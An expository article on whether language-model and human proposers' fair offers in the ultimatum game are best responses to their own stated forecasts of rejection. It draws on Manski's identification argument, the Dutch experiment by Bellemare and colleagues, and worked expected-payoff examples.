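# Testing whether AI agents' fair offers are best responses to their own forecasts of rejection

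## Why a fair offer does not reveal its motive

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed, and if the responder rejects, both get nothing. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first ultimatum game experiment in 1982. Economists have used the game ever since to study fairness, because proposers tend to offer much more than a self-interested player would seem to need to.

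Researchers now have large language models play the same game, and many of these models also offer close to half. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) raises the question of what such behaviour is evidence of in economic simulations with language models generally. A model that offers 5 units out of 10 may be trying to avoid rejection, or it may favour an equal split for its own sake. One way to find out is to ask the proposer how likely each possible offer is to be rejected, calculate which offer would earn it the most if those forecasts were right, and compare that offer with the one it made.

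### What selfish players would do, and what people do

Suppose two players divide 10 units of money, offers come in whole units, and both players care only about money. A responder offered 1 accepts, because rejecting the offer would leave them with nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers 1 and keeps 9. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, point out that this textbook prediction assumes both that the proposer wants as much money as possible and that the proposer expects the responder to accept any positive offer. If either assumption is false, the prediction can fail.

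It does fail with people. The average human offer across 37 studies in different cultures is about 40 percent of the sum, a figure that *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses as a benchmark for language models. Responders vary a good deal in what they accept. In *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, Castillo, Cross and Freer had 83 people play a series of ultimatum games that differed in the size of the sum and the cost of dividing it. Thirty-one accepted every offer in every game, while 41 rejected at least one offer per game on average. So a proposer who makes a low offer to a stranger runs a real risk of rejection, though such offers are often accepted.

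### Two motives, one offer

A fair offer has two possible explanations. Under strategic fairness, the proposer expects the responder to reject a lower offer. Under intrinsic fairness, the proposer values the responder's payoff, or an equal outcome, for its own sake.

Suppose two proposers each have 10 units to split with a stranger. The first cares only about her own money and is convinced that the stranger will reject anything below 5, so she offers 5. The second is sure that the stranger would accept 2, but he offers 5 because he thinks an even split is right. An observer who sees only the offers cannot tell the proposers apart. But if both learned that the stranger had to accept any offer, the first would keep everything and the second would presumably still offer 5.

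A proposer's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the responder accepting each possible offer. A *best response* is the offer that would earn the proposer the most money on average if that belief were correct. An offer can therefore be a best response to a wrong belief. The first proposer's offer of 5 is a best response to her belief even if every responder would have accepted 3.

The economist Charles Manski made the general point about games of this kind in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games* (2002), and he worked through an example in *Measuring Expectations* (2004). Experimental economists had taken the frequent even splits as evidence of a widespread preference for fairness. Manski imagined a population of proposers with two possible motives and three possible beliefs, which makes six types. Some want only their own money. The others have a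 strong form of fairness and care equally about both payoffs; formally, they maximise the expected product of the two amounts. For a sum of 10 units, the six types make these offers:

| Belief about the responder | Wants own money only | Cares equally about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance climbs from one half at an offer of 0 to certainty at 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Chance of acceptance climbs from zero at an offer of 0 to certainty at 5 | 5 | 5 |
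| Chance of acceptance climbs from zero at an offer of 0 to certainty only at 10 | 5 | 6.67 |

Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those have no interest in fairness. In the middle row, the offer is the same whatever the motive.

The offers of 2.5 and 6.67 seem to reveal the proposer's motive, but only because Manski allowed just three beliefs. If a proposer may believe anything, self-interest can account for any offer that leaves the proposer with some money. For example, a proposer who is certain that responders refuse everything below 7 earns the most by offering 7. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that several combinations of preference and belief fit the same choices equally well, and collecting more choices of the same kind does not narrow them down.

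### Filling in the missing belief

Researchers usually address this problem by assuming what proposers believe. The standard assumption is *rational expectations*, meaning that proposers know the true acceptance rates. Researchers take those rates from responders' actual decisions, treat them as the proposers' beliefs, and attribute any part of the offers that these beliefs don't explain to preferences.

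Manski thought it "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that people's expectations are even roughly correct as a rule. A proposer who wants to know how strangers react to an offer of 3 has to infer it from limited evidence, just as an economist does, and economists often fail to settle such questions with far more data. The abstract of *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* objects that if an experiment is meant to find out what types of decision maker there are, assuming correct expectations amounts to supposing that the subjects already know.

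Assuming rational expectations can also lead a researcher to the wrong motive. Suppose that responders accept an offer of 3 nearly every time, but a purely selfish proposer who has never seen them decide fears they will reject it, so she offers 5. A researcher who assumes her forecast is accurate sees no monetary reason for the extra 2 units and concludes that she values fairness, although she offered more only because her forecast was wrong. Bellemare and colleagues found such errors in a large Dutch sample, where proposers' average forecasts were well off the actual acceptance rates.

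Methods that assume less about players also support weaker conclusions about their motives. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* describes a method that does not assume rational expectations, but it generally gives only bounds on how common each type is, not exact shares. Castillo and colleagues assume only that a player welcomes any change that raises both payoffs and raises her own by at least as much as the other player's, and that she believes others do too. Of their 83 proposers, 69 made choices that fully passed the resulting consistency test. But a completely selfish player meets these assumptions, as do players in the standard economic models of fairness, so passing the test does not reveal a proposer's motive.

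Manski argued that economists should address this problem by asking people to state their expectations as probabilities and using the answers to check or replace the assumptions. Bellemare and colleagues did this in the ultimatum game by asking proposers how many out of 100 people would accept each possible offer.

Without the forecast, an offer of 5 could come from any of four types in the table above. The forecast shows the researcher which row the proposer is in. In the first row, a proposer who wants only money offers 2.5, so one who offers 5 is giving up expected money for some other reason. In the third row, a proposer who wants only money offers 5, and only a higher offer needs another explanation. The middle row remains ambiguous because selfish and fair-minded proposers there have the same forecast and make the same offer. An offer above the best response therefore counts against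 pure self-interest, while an offer equal to it is compatible with both motives.

All of this assumes that proposers base their offers on the forecasts they state, which is a substantial assumption for people and a larger one for language models.

### Language models as proposers

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. To use one as a player in an experiment, a researcher writes out the rules, tells the model its role, asks for a decision, and reads the number out of the model's text reply. The template in *BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of behavioural-science tasks for AI models, is typical. It assigns the model the role of proposer with a hypothetical $100 to divide, describes the consequences of acceptance and rejection, and requests one specific amount in square brackets. It includes no question about what the model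 predicts the responder will do.

In a bare set-up like this, an AI agent carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless the researcher puts it in the text, so a researcher can ask the same model the same question repeatedly, each time in a fresh context. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) repeated each version of their ultimatum game 100 times, with the model's randomness setting high enough for its answers to vary. This produced a distribution of offers from one model, whereas a one-shot experiment with people gets a single offer from each person.

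Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including the ultimatum game, which is the broadest recent evidence on what models offer. Anthropic's models offered between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, at or above the human average, while OpenAI's newest models in the study offered less. These figures call for some caution because Affonso does not report a separate offer for each model, and the most advanced ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played each game only once against each opponent, all of which followed fixed strategies. Most of the games also ran for ten rounds with the full history visible. If the ultimatum game did too, even a selfish proposer may have made a generous offer in response to an earlier rejection or to avoid a future one.

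In its written reasoning across the games, Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words, against 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. Frequent use of the word does not establish the motive, because a proposer who worries that the responder will reject an unfair split has as much reason to mention fairness as one who wants the split to be equal.

Affonso's data also show that two models can behave alike for different reasons. In the study's ten-round cooperation games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by exploiting a partner but risks retaliation in later rounds. In the ninth round, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 55.6 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 54.1 percent. In the tenth, when retaliation was no longer possible, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 56.9 percent and Gemini 3 Pro fell to zero. Gemini's cooperation evidently depended on what the other player could still do. Affonso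 is less certain about Claude's cooperation, which may reflect a value that the model holds to the end, or may mean only that the model doesn't apply the reasoning that makes the last round special.

The corresponding test in bargaining removes the responder's power to reject, which turns the ultimatum game into the dictator game. People give about 28 percent on average in the dictator game. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave 46.4 percent, so the risk of rejection cannot fully explain fair offers in every model. But the dictator game is a different game with a different prompt, and the result does not show what the model forecast when rejection was possible.

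The identification problem has already arisen in research on models. Corazzini and colleagues had Gemma-7B, another small open model, play both roles. As proposer, it offered 46 to 48 percent on average when the prompt gave the players a gender. As responder, it accepted almost any positive amount. From its average offer, they estimated its aversion to being ahead of the other player, which they also call guilt, at 0.542 per unit of difference, compared with typical human values of 0.2 to 0.3.

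That is a strong claim about preferences. Handing over one unit lowers the proposer's payoff by 1 and narrows the gap between the players by 2, so a proposer who puts a weight above one half on the gap would rather share equally even if the responder had no say. But a proposer with a weight of zero would make the same offers if it expected responders to reject anything much below half. Gemma could have expected this even though it was lenient as a responder, because a model trained on human writing may well expect responders to behave like humans. The experiment recorded what Gemma offered and accepted, but not how it expected responders to behave.

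## Calculating the offer that an agent's own forecasts recommend

If Corazzini and colleagues had also asked Gemma how likely responders were to accept each amount, they could have checked whether its near-equal offers made sense as a way to earn money. Gemma's answers would have formed an *acceptance curve*, the proposer's stated probability of acceptance for each possible offer. Finding the best offer from this curve takes only multiplication, but the result can depend on one or two of the probabilities.

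### From forecasts to a best response

Call the sum S, the offer s, and the proposer's stated probability that the responder accepts it q(s). If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps S − s, and otherwise the proposer gets nothing. Castillo and colleagues accordingly treat an offer as a lottery ticket whose chance of winning is the proposer's own belief. On average the ticket earns

expected money = q(s) × (S − s)

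and the best-response offer is the one for which this number is highest. Raising the offer usually improves the chance of acceptance but leaves less for the proposer to keep.

Suppose a fairly optimistic proposer has 10 units to divide and makes these forecasts:

| Offer | Stated chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps | Expected money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 9 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 8 | 3.60 |
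| 3 | 0.70 | 7 | 4.90 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 6 | **5.40** |
| 5 | 0.98 | 5 | 4.90 |

Her best response is 4. Offers above 5 cannot beat it, because even an offer of 6 would leave her only 4 units if every responder accepted. An offer of 0 would beat it only if she forecast more than a 54 percent chance of acceptance, and she forecasts just 15 percent for an offer of 1.

Now suppose she offers 5. Her *surplus offer* is her actual offer minus the best-response offer, or 1 unit. Her *expected sacrifice* is the expected money she gives up by offering 5 instead of 4, which is 5.40 − 4.90 = 0.50, or about 9 percent of the best response's expected earnings.

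A pessimist playing the same game might make these forecasts:

| Offer | Stated chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps | Expected money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 8 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 7 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 5 | **4.90** |

If the pessimist offers 5, his surplus and his sacrifice are both zero. He and the optimist both give an offer of 5 a 98 percent chance of acceptance, so asking them only about that offer would reveal no difference between them. They disagree about lower offers. Going from 4 to 5 reduces what a proposer keeps from 6 to 5, which raises his expected earnings only if the chance of acceptance rises by more than a fifth of its starting value. The optimist expects it to rise by about 9 percent, and the pessimist by about 31 percent.

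The calculation can distinguish selfish from fair-minded proposers only if the sum is large enough. Corazzini and colleagues used sums from 2 to 10 units and allowed only whole-unit offers. With a sum of 2, an offer of 1 is the even split, and it is also the best response unless the proposer thinks an offer of 0 is at least half as likely to be accepted as an offer of 1. Selfish and fair-minded proposers would therefore nearly always make the same offer.

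### How much error the result can bear

The optimist's surplus depends mostly on her forecast for an offer of 4. That offer earns more than an offer of 5 only if 6 × q(4) is greater than 4.90, so q(4) must be above 0.817. Her forecast was 0.90, and the next lower answer for someone who rounds to the nearest tenth is 0.80. With that forecast, an offer of 4 would earn 4.80, and offers of 3 and 5 would tie for best at 4.90. Her offer of 5 would then be a best response to her forecasts, and it would no longer be evidence against pure self-interest.

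Several forecasts may be wrong at once. Castillo and colleagues considered a measurement error of 5 percentage points when they checked whether people's stated beliefs met the assumptions of their theory. With the same allowance here, the optimist's true belief about the chance of acceptance could be as low as 0.85 for an offer of 4 and as high as 1.00 for an offer of 5. The offer of 4 would still earn slightly more, 5.10 against 5.00, so her offer of 5 would still be more than her best response. The exact surplus is less certain, because if her true beliefs were 0.75 for an offer of 3 and 0.85 for an offer of 4, her best response would be 3 and her surplus would be 2.

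The pessimist's result changes under the same allowance. If his true beliefs were 0.80 for an offer of 4 and 0.93 for an offer of 5, the offer of 4 would earn 4.80 and the offer of 5 only 4.65. His offer of 5, which looked like a best response, would then have a surplus of 1.

### The flat-maximum problem

A proposer who forecasts acceptance probabilities of 0.71, 0.81 and 0.98 for offers of 3, 4 and 5 out of 10 can expect to earn 4.97, 4.86 and 4.90 respectively. The best response is 3, so an offer of 5 has a surplus of 2 units, a fifth of the whole sum, but an expected sacrifice of only 0.07. Economists call this a *flat maximum* because a large departure from the best choice barely reduces expected earnings.

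Researchers disputed this problem in studies of first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. People in experiments bid more than the theory predicts for bidders who are indifferent to risk. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected that researchers had measured how far bids were from the prediction, when it was more natural to measure how much expected money bidders lost by deviating from it. He concluded that the evidence was too weak to reject the simple theories when measured this way.

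Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), whose experimental work Harrison had criticised, disagreed in a comment also titled *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*. They pointed out that utility theory provides no scale on which a loss counts as small, and objected that Harrison had reported only median losses. A median bid has little chance of winning an auction, so changing it costs little, and the median does not show the larger losses of other bidders. In one series of their experiments, actual profits averaged $22.48, while the bids that the theory predicts would have earned $48.42.

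A more direct test was to raise the payoffs. If people overbid because mistakes cost them little money, larger payoffs should make mistakes cost more and bring the bids down. Cox and colleagues had tripled the payoffs in some experiments, and Smith and Walker later multiplied them by as much as 20, but the bids did not move towards the prediction. The low cost of mistakes was therefore a poor explanation of overbidding in those auctions, though it could still explain some other departure from a best response.

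In the ultimatum game, the sacrifice indicates how strong a motive would have to be to explain the offer. A proposer who gives up 0.07 units to offer 5 instead of 3 may have only a slight preference for the even split, or may not have bothered to work out the difference. But the sacrifice does not show whether an offer is above or below the best response. In the optimist's table, offers of 3 and 5 both sacrifice 0.50 units, although 3 is below the best response and 5 is above it. A researcher therefore has to report both the surplus and the sacrifice.

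The effect of raising the stakes is harder to interpret with a language model. A researcher can replace $10 with $1,000 in a prompt at no cost, but a larger hypothetical sum may not give the model any more reason to avoid a mistake.

### Forecasts and actual acceptance rates

The best responses in the tables above are *subjective*, because they rest on the proposer's own forecasts. The *objective* best response is the offer that would have earned the most given the rates at which responders actually accept, so it depends on who the responders are. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which 58 percent of American students accepted an offer of a tenth of the sum, compared with 2 percent of Kenyan farmers. Everyone in both groups accepted half. With 10 units to divide, an offer of 1 would earn the proposer an average of 5.22 from the students,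 slightly more than the 5 from an even split, but only 0.18 from the farmers.

An offer's objective surplus can differ greatly from the surplus calculated from the agent's own forecasts. If responders accept every positive offer, as Gemma nearly did, an offer of 5 out of 10 has an objective surplus of 4 units and a sacrifice of 4 units. Under the pessimist's mistaken forecasts, the same offer has no surplus.

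Experience may not correct such a mistake, because a proposer who always offers 5 never sees how responders react to an offer of 3. Fudenberg and Levine (1997), in *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, point out that a choice can be wrong given how opponents actually play but still be the best given what the player has been able to learn. In the experiments they examined, players lost little by such choices, between $0.03 and $0.64 on average with stakes of $2 to $30.

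Many studies have data only on actual rejection rates. For instance, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2004) estimated in *Foundations of Human Sociality* how often people in small-scale societies reject each offer, and considered whether risk-averse proposers would respond to those rates with the offers they actually made. Errors in such estimates can change which offer appears best. Suppose that 98 percent of responders accept an offer of 5, and a researcher tests an offer of 4 on 30 people. If 25 accept, the estimated acceptance rate is 0.833 and 4 appears better, but if 24 accept, the estimate is 0.80 and 5 appears better.

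The Dutch experiment by Bellemare and colleagues illustrates the objective calculation with real data. Proposers divided 1,000 points, worth 10 euros, by choosing from eight splits, none of them exactly equal. Responders accepted an offer of 450 points 93 percent of the time and an offer of 550 points 91 percent of the time, so the lower offer earned proposers about 512 points on average and the higher one about 410. Every other offer earned much less; the next lower one, 300 points, earned 224. Yet 39 percent of proposers offered 450 and 53 percent offered 550. Based on the actual acceptance rates, those who offered 550 gave up about a fifth of what they could have expected to earn, but this does not show how many of them knew it.

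### Noisy choices and repeated samples

So far the calculation has assumed that a proposer who wants only money always picks the offer with the highest expected money. Real choices are less exact. Bellemare and colleagues allow for this by adding a random error to the value of each option and assuming that the proposer picks the option with the highest total. With the kind of error they assume, the chance of each choice follows a *logit rule*. For a proposer who values only money, it is

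probability of offering s = exp(E(s)/λ) ÷ the sum of exp(E(t)/λ) over all possible offers t

where E(s) is the expected money from offer s and λ (lambda) is the amount of noise. When λ is close to zero, the proposer nearly always makes the best-response offer. When λ is very large, the proposer picks almost at random. In between, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

If the optimist cares only about money, λ is 0.5, and she considers only the five offers in her table, she offers 4 about 57 percent of the time and 3 and 5 about 21 percent each. A single offer of 5 is therefore weak evidence that she wants anything besides money. If she offered 5 in 80 games out of 100, that would be hard to explain as noise, because the rule predicts more offers of 4 than of 5 and about as many offers of 3 as of 5.

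Mistakes do not always cancel out like this. At the actual Dutch acceptance rates, raising an offer from 450 to 550 points reduces a proposer's expected earnings by about 102 points, while lowering it to 300 reduces them by about 288. With λ at 100 points, proposers who knew the rates and wanted only money would offer 550 about six times as often as 300. Their average offer would be above the best response even though none of them cared about fairness. Noise alone still cannot explain the Dutch proposers' choices. Under the logit rule, the best offer is always the most common, but they chose 550 more often than 450. Many of them must have expected different acceptance rates or cared about something other than their own money.

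A researcher can estimate the noise in a language model's offers from repeated runs of the same question. When Corazzini and colleagues gave the players a gender, the average spread of Gemma's offers was about 6 percent of the sum with a male responder and about 8 percent with a female one. The model's randomness setting, called the *temperature*, acts on its choice of words regardless of what those words are worth in money. It is therefore not the same as λ, which a researcher has to estimate from the offers.

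The forecasts also vary from run to run, and each sampled acceptance curve has its own best response. Averaging the curves before calculating the sacrifice can understate it considerably. For example, a model might always offer 5 but state the optimist's forecasts in half its runs and the pessimist's in the other half. On the averaged forecasts, an offer of 4 earns 4.95 and an offer of 5 earns 4.90, so the sacrifice appears to be 0.05. When calculated separately for each run, the sacrifice is 0.50 in the optimistic runs and zero in the pessimistic runs, for an average of 0.25.

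The researcher also needs to know which forecast goes with which offer. Suppose a model offers 5 in 60 of 100 conversations and 4 in the other 40. In 100 separate conversations, its forecasts make 5 the best response 60 times and 4 the best response 40 times. The totals match, but the researcher can't tell from them whether each offer was the best response to the forecasts the model would have given in that conversation. Collecting the forecast and the offer in the same conversation solves this, but the first answer may influence the second.

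### The possible verdicts

An offer is *at* the best response if no other offer has a higher expected payoff under the proposer's forecasts, even when those forecasts shift by as much as their likely error. Such an offer is consistent with both motives.

An offer is *above* the best response if some lower offer earns more for every forecast in the same range. The optimist's offer of 5 is above the best response with an allowance of 5 percentage points, but not with one of 10. Under the smaller allowance, her sacrifice ranges from 0.10 to 1.05 units, and the researcher should report that range along with the central figure of 0.50. If she acted on these forecasts, maximising expected money does not explain her offer. Inequity aversion could explain it, but so could risk aversion, since an offer of 5 is safer than an offer of 4.

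An offer can also be below the best response, as when the optimist offers 3. Fairness would not normally explain this, but ill will towards the responder might. In *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, Costa-Gomes and Zauner fitted a model of preferences to earlier experiments in those four countries. They concluded that proposers in Israel and Japan maximised their expected payoff, while proposers in the United States and Slovenia put a negative value on the responder's earnings, which leads a proposer to offer less than would maximise her own expected payoff. A language model whose offers fall below its best response may instead be making an arithmetic mistake or not using its stated forecasts.

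The verdict is *undecided* if the likely error in the forecasts is large enough to change the answer. With an allowance of 5 points, the verdict on the pessimist's offer of 5 is undecided, because the offer is a best response to some of the permitted forecasts and one unit too high for others. Asking a model the same question many more times will narrow the range if the error is random variation between answers, but it will not help if the wording of the question pushes all the answers in one direction.

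## What human proposers' forecasts explain about their offers

To judge whether a proposer's offer is a best response to their own forecasts, a researcher needs the offer and a full acceptance curve from the same person. Bellemare and colleagues collected both in March 2004 from an internet panel that represents the Dutch population. The participants were 18 to 89 years old, with a median age of 48, whereas much of the earlier evidence came from students.

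### The Dutch experiment

The researchers randomly assigned people to the ultimatum game or the dictator game, and to one of the two roles. They analysed the choices of 377 proposers and 335 responders in the ultimatum game and 260 proposers in the dictator game. Each proposer could offer 0, 150, 300, 450, 550, 700, 850 or all 1,000 points. The researchers left out the equal split so that every proposer had to give either less or more than half.

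Responders in the ultimatum game used the *strategy method*, meaning they accepted or rejected each of the eight possible offers before learning which one they had received. The researchers therefore knew the true acceptance rate even for offers that almost nobody made.

Each ultimatum proposer made an offer before stating any forecasts, so the forecast questions could not influence the offer. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the proposers to estimate how many people out of 100 would accept each of the eight offers, and the rest to estimate how many would reject each one. They paid participants according to the outcome of the game but paid nothing for accurate forecasts.

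### What the proposers expected

Acceptance was highest for the two nearly equal offers and fell to 55 percent for offers of all 1,000 points, because many responders disliked getting far more than the proposer as well as far less. About 43 percent of responders accepted only a middle range of offers. Many proposers predicted that acceptance would drop for very generous offers, although they had no chance to learn this from play. They did not predict how sharply acceptance rises near the middle.

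The table compares actual acceptance rates with the beliefs that Bellemare and colleagues estimated for their model's reference group, after removing the effect of the question's wording. Age, education and income made no significant difference to beliefs, so the reference group is a reasonable guide to the other groups.

| Offer | Estimated belief | Actual acceptance | Expected points on the belief | Expected points at the actual rate |
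|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 5% | 107 | 50 |
| 150 | 31.1% | 15% | 264 | 128 |
| 300 | 41.9% | 32% | 293 | 224 |
| 450 | 54.3% | 93% | **299** | **512** |
| 550 | 58.8% | 91% | 265 | 410 |
| 700 | 49.0% | 68% | 147 | 204 |
| 850 | 44.0% | 58% | 66 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 33.9% | 55% | 0 | 0 |

These beliefs were too pessimistic about nearly equal offers and too optimistic about low ones. An offer of 450 is the best response in both columns, but it earns 288 points more than an offer of 300 at the actual rates and only 6 more on the estimated beliefs. A proposer with these beliefs who cared only about expected money would therefore have almost no reason to prefer 450 to 300. Yet 450 was a common offer, while only 4 percent of proposers offered 300.

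A proposer with the estimated beliefs would give up 34 expected points, or about 11 percent, by making the most common offer, 550, instead of offering 450. At the actual rejection rates, the loss would be 102 points. A researcher who assumed rational expectations would therefore overstate how much these proposers thought they were sacrificing.

However, an average curve hides a lot of disagreement among proposers. *Actions and Beliefs* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2005), an earlier version of the study, reported that forecasts for an offer of 450 were spread over the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. Almost half of the proposers were certain that responders would accept an offer of all 1,000 points, and about a quarter were certain that responders would reject it. Proposers who disagree this much can have quite different best responses.

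### How the wording changed the forecasts

Proposers gave lower chances of acceptance when asked about acceptance than when asked about rejection. Bellemare and colleagues estimate that a proposer in the reference group would give an offer of 150 points about a 17 percent chance of acceptance when asked about acceptance, and 45 percent when asked about rejection. For an offer of 300 points, the figures are 31 and 53 percent. The gap is much smaller near the even split, with figures of 51 and 57 percent for an offer of 450.

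A gap of this kind can change whether an offer counts as a best response. With the acceptance wording, the best response is to offer 450, which has an expected value of 283 points, compared with 216 for an offer of 300 and 145 for an offer of 150. With the rejection wording, the best response is to offer 150, which has an expected value of 383 points, compared with 315 for an offer of 450. An offer of 450 would therefore have no surplus under the acceptance wording and a surplus of 300 points under the rejection wording.

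Both groups saw the questions after making their offers, and each proposer was randomly assigned one of the two wordings. The groups' beliefs while choosing were presumably alike on average, so at least one set of answers must differ from the beliefs behind the offers. Bellemare and colleagues assumed that the two wordings distort the answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, which places the true belief halfway between the two sets of answers. They needed an assumption like this to separate the beliefs from the distortion, but it cannot be confirmed from the forecasts alone. If the rejection wording produced the more accurate answers, the proposers were more generous than the table above suggests.

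One possible cause is that people give too little probability to whichever event a question names. At an offer of 150, for instance, the forecasts were 17 percent for acceptance and 55 percent for rejection, which add up to only 72 percent. Bellemare and colleagues linked their result to earlier psychological research in which the stated chances of an event and its opposite summed to less than one. In the 2008 paper, they suggested instead that proposers see responders as losing more by rejecting 150 points than they gain by accepting them.

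### Estimating beliefs and preferences together

Bellemare and colleagues did not calculate a surplus for each proposer. They estimated which combination of beliefs and preferences best explained all the offers, forecasts and responder decisions in the ultimatum game. Their model gives each player a utility of the form

utility = own payoff − α × (points behind the other player) − β × (points ahead of the other player)

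α (alpha) measures how much a player minds having less than the other player, and β (beta) measures how much they mind having more. Both are zero for someone who cares only about money. The full model adds squared terms, so a player's dislike of each additional point of inequality can change as the gap widens.

The proposer values an offer at its utility if accepted times Q, the probability the proposer assigns to the responder accepting it. A rejected offer has zero utility because both players get nothing. The proposer then chooses an offer by the logit rule from the earlier calculation, with utility in place of money.

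The model estimates beliefs and preferences jointly because the two may be related. Proposers who expect many rejections may also dislike inequality more. If so, a researcher who simply compared forecasts with offers would attribute to fear of rejection some generosity that comes from dislike of inequality. The relation remains unclear in this study. The text of the 2008 paper describes optimistic proposers as less averse to having less than the other player, but its table of estimates shows a strong positive correlation, and the 2005 version also found a positive one.

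The model also allows for error in the forecasts. In the 2008 estimates, the error in a single answer has a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, even after the correction for wording. In the earlier example, an allowance of 5 points left the pessimist's offer undecided, so errors this large would leave most individual offers undecided. The forecasts are therefore better evidence about groups of proposers than about individual proposers.

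The share of the variation attributed to error also depends on the model. After accounting for background characteristics and the particular offer, the 2008 version attributed 36 percent of the remaining variation in forecasts to lasting differences in optimism between people and the rest to error. The 2005 version had attributed 93 percent to optimism.

### Stated beliefs against rational expectations

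To test whether the forecasts were worth collecting, the researchers estimated a second model with rational expectations, in which every proposer knew the actual acceptance rates. *Supplement to “Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population”* (2008) gives the detailed results. The two models predicted the offers of ultimatum proposers as a whole about equally well. The model with stated beliefs predicted that 40 percent would offer 450 and 51 percent would offer 550. The model with rational expectations predicted 39 and 51 percent, and the actual figures were 39 and 53 percent. Offers alone therefore gave little reason to prefer one account of the proposers' motives to the other, which is the identification problem that Manski described.

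The models differed more for proposers under 35. The model with rational expectations predicted that 12 percent of them would offer 150 points, while the model with stated beliefs predicted just under 2 percent. Fewer than 2 percent made that offer.

The dictator game provided a harder test, since Bellemare and colleagues had used none of its data in the estimation. Recipients in this game cannot reject an offer, so the researchers set every acceptance probability to one and predicted the amounts given from preferences alone. A model that misclassified strategic fairness as intrinsic fairness, or the reverse, should predict these amounts poorly.

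| Amount given by dictators | Actual | Predicted with stated beliefs | Predicted with rational expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3% | 6.9% | 67.1% |
| 150 | 1.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| 300 | 10.8% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| 450 | 51.1% | 44.2% | 2.0% |
| 550 | 25.0% | 31.1% | 28.5% |
| 700 or more | 4.2% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

The model with stated beliefs predicted somewhat too many dictators at 550 and too few at 450, but was otherwise close. The model with rational expectations predicted that two thirds of dictators would keep everything, but only one in fourteen did.

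Its average estimate of β for proposers was 3.1, compared with 1.3 in the model with stated beliefs, so the mistake did not come from treating proposers as selfish throughout. But the estimates also included a large, imprecisely estimated squared term with the opposite effect. Together, the average estimates imply a dislike of being ahead that grows until the gap reaches about 670 points and then shrinks. People with such preferences would either share almost equally or keep everything, which is what the model predicted for dictators. The ultimatum offers probably contained little information about how proposers feel about keeping everything, because responders accept an offer of 0 so rarely that a proposer who knows this will avoid it whatever her preferences.

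The model with rational expectations gives all proposers the same accurate beliefs, so the comparison doesn't show whether it fails because it ignores their disagreements, their average error or both. In addition, the model with stated beliefs uses corrected forecasts, not the raw answers. Bellemare and colleagues tried the raw answers in the 2005 version. Offers then looked much less noisy than under rational expectations, but the predictions were still worse than with corrected forecasts.

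### Who was strategic and who was fair

Of proposers under 35, 50 percent offered 450 points and 36 percent offered 550. Among those over 54, 28 percent offered 450 and 66 percent offered 550. Since beliefs hardly varied with age, Bellemare and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to preferences. Responders' decisions were consistent with this explanation, as 87 percent of those under 35 would have accepted an offer of all 1,000 points, compared with 31 percent of those over 54.

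Two hypothetical proposers show how the model can be used to separate the motives. Both have the reference group's beliefs from the first table and an α of 0.3. The first has a β of 0.3. As a dictator she keeps everything, because 1,000 points minus 0.3 × 1,000 leaves a utility of 700, more than any other split would give her. In the ultimatum game, she makes a nearly equal offer only because the responder can reject it. Responders would probably reject an offer of nothing, and her expected utility is highest at an offer of 450, where it is 0.543 × 520, or about 282, compared with 243 at an offer of 300.

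The second proposer has a β of 1.5. He gives 550 points both as a dictator and in the ultimatum game, so removing the responder's power to reject doesn't change how much he gives.

Bellemare and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison with their full estimates for four groups of men without jobs, divided by age and education. All four groups made mostly fair offers in the simulated ultimatum game. In the simulated dictator game, the young, highly educated group was the most selfish, and age mattered more than education. The researchers concluded that young, educated people made fair offers for strategic reasons, while older and less educated people made them because they disliked inequality.

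This conclusion is about simulated groups, and the sample included only 66 ultimatum proposers under 35. Even the strategic proposers in the model need some dislike of being ahead to settle clearly on 450, because offers of 300 and 450 are almost equally good for a proposer with the reference group's beliefs and no interest in fairness. The result is still a reason for caution about student samples, because students resemble the group whose fair offers depended most on the threat of rejection.

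### Nine games without forecasts

Castillo and colleagues asked how much they could learn from proposers' choices if they assumed very little about beliefs. Their 83 subjects made offers in nine ultimatum games, each with 13 possible splits. Giving the responder a dollar cost the proposer only 20 or 33 cents in some games and as much as 5 dollars in others. This variation let the researchers check whether each person's offers were consistent with one another.

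A proposer's choices in two games can be inconsistent with each other. Suppose that in the first game she has $48 and each dollar she gives costs her $2. She gives $20 and keeps $8, although she could have given $8 and kept $32. In the second game she has $24 and each dollar she gives costs her 50 cents. She gives $8 and keeps $20, although she could have given $20 and kept $14. In each game she passed over a split that gave the responder the same amount as her choice in the other game and left more for herself. Under the theory's assumptions, no stable ranking of the splits fits both choices.

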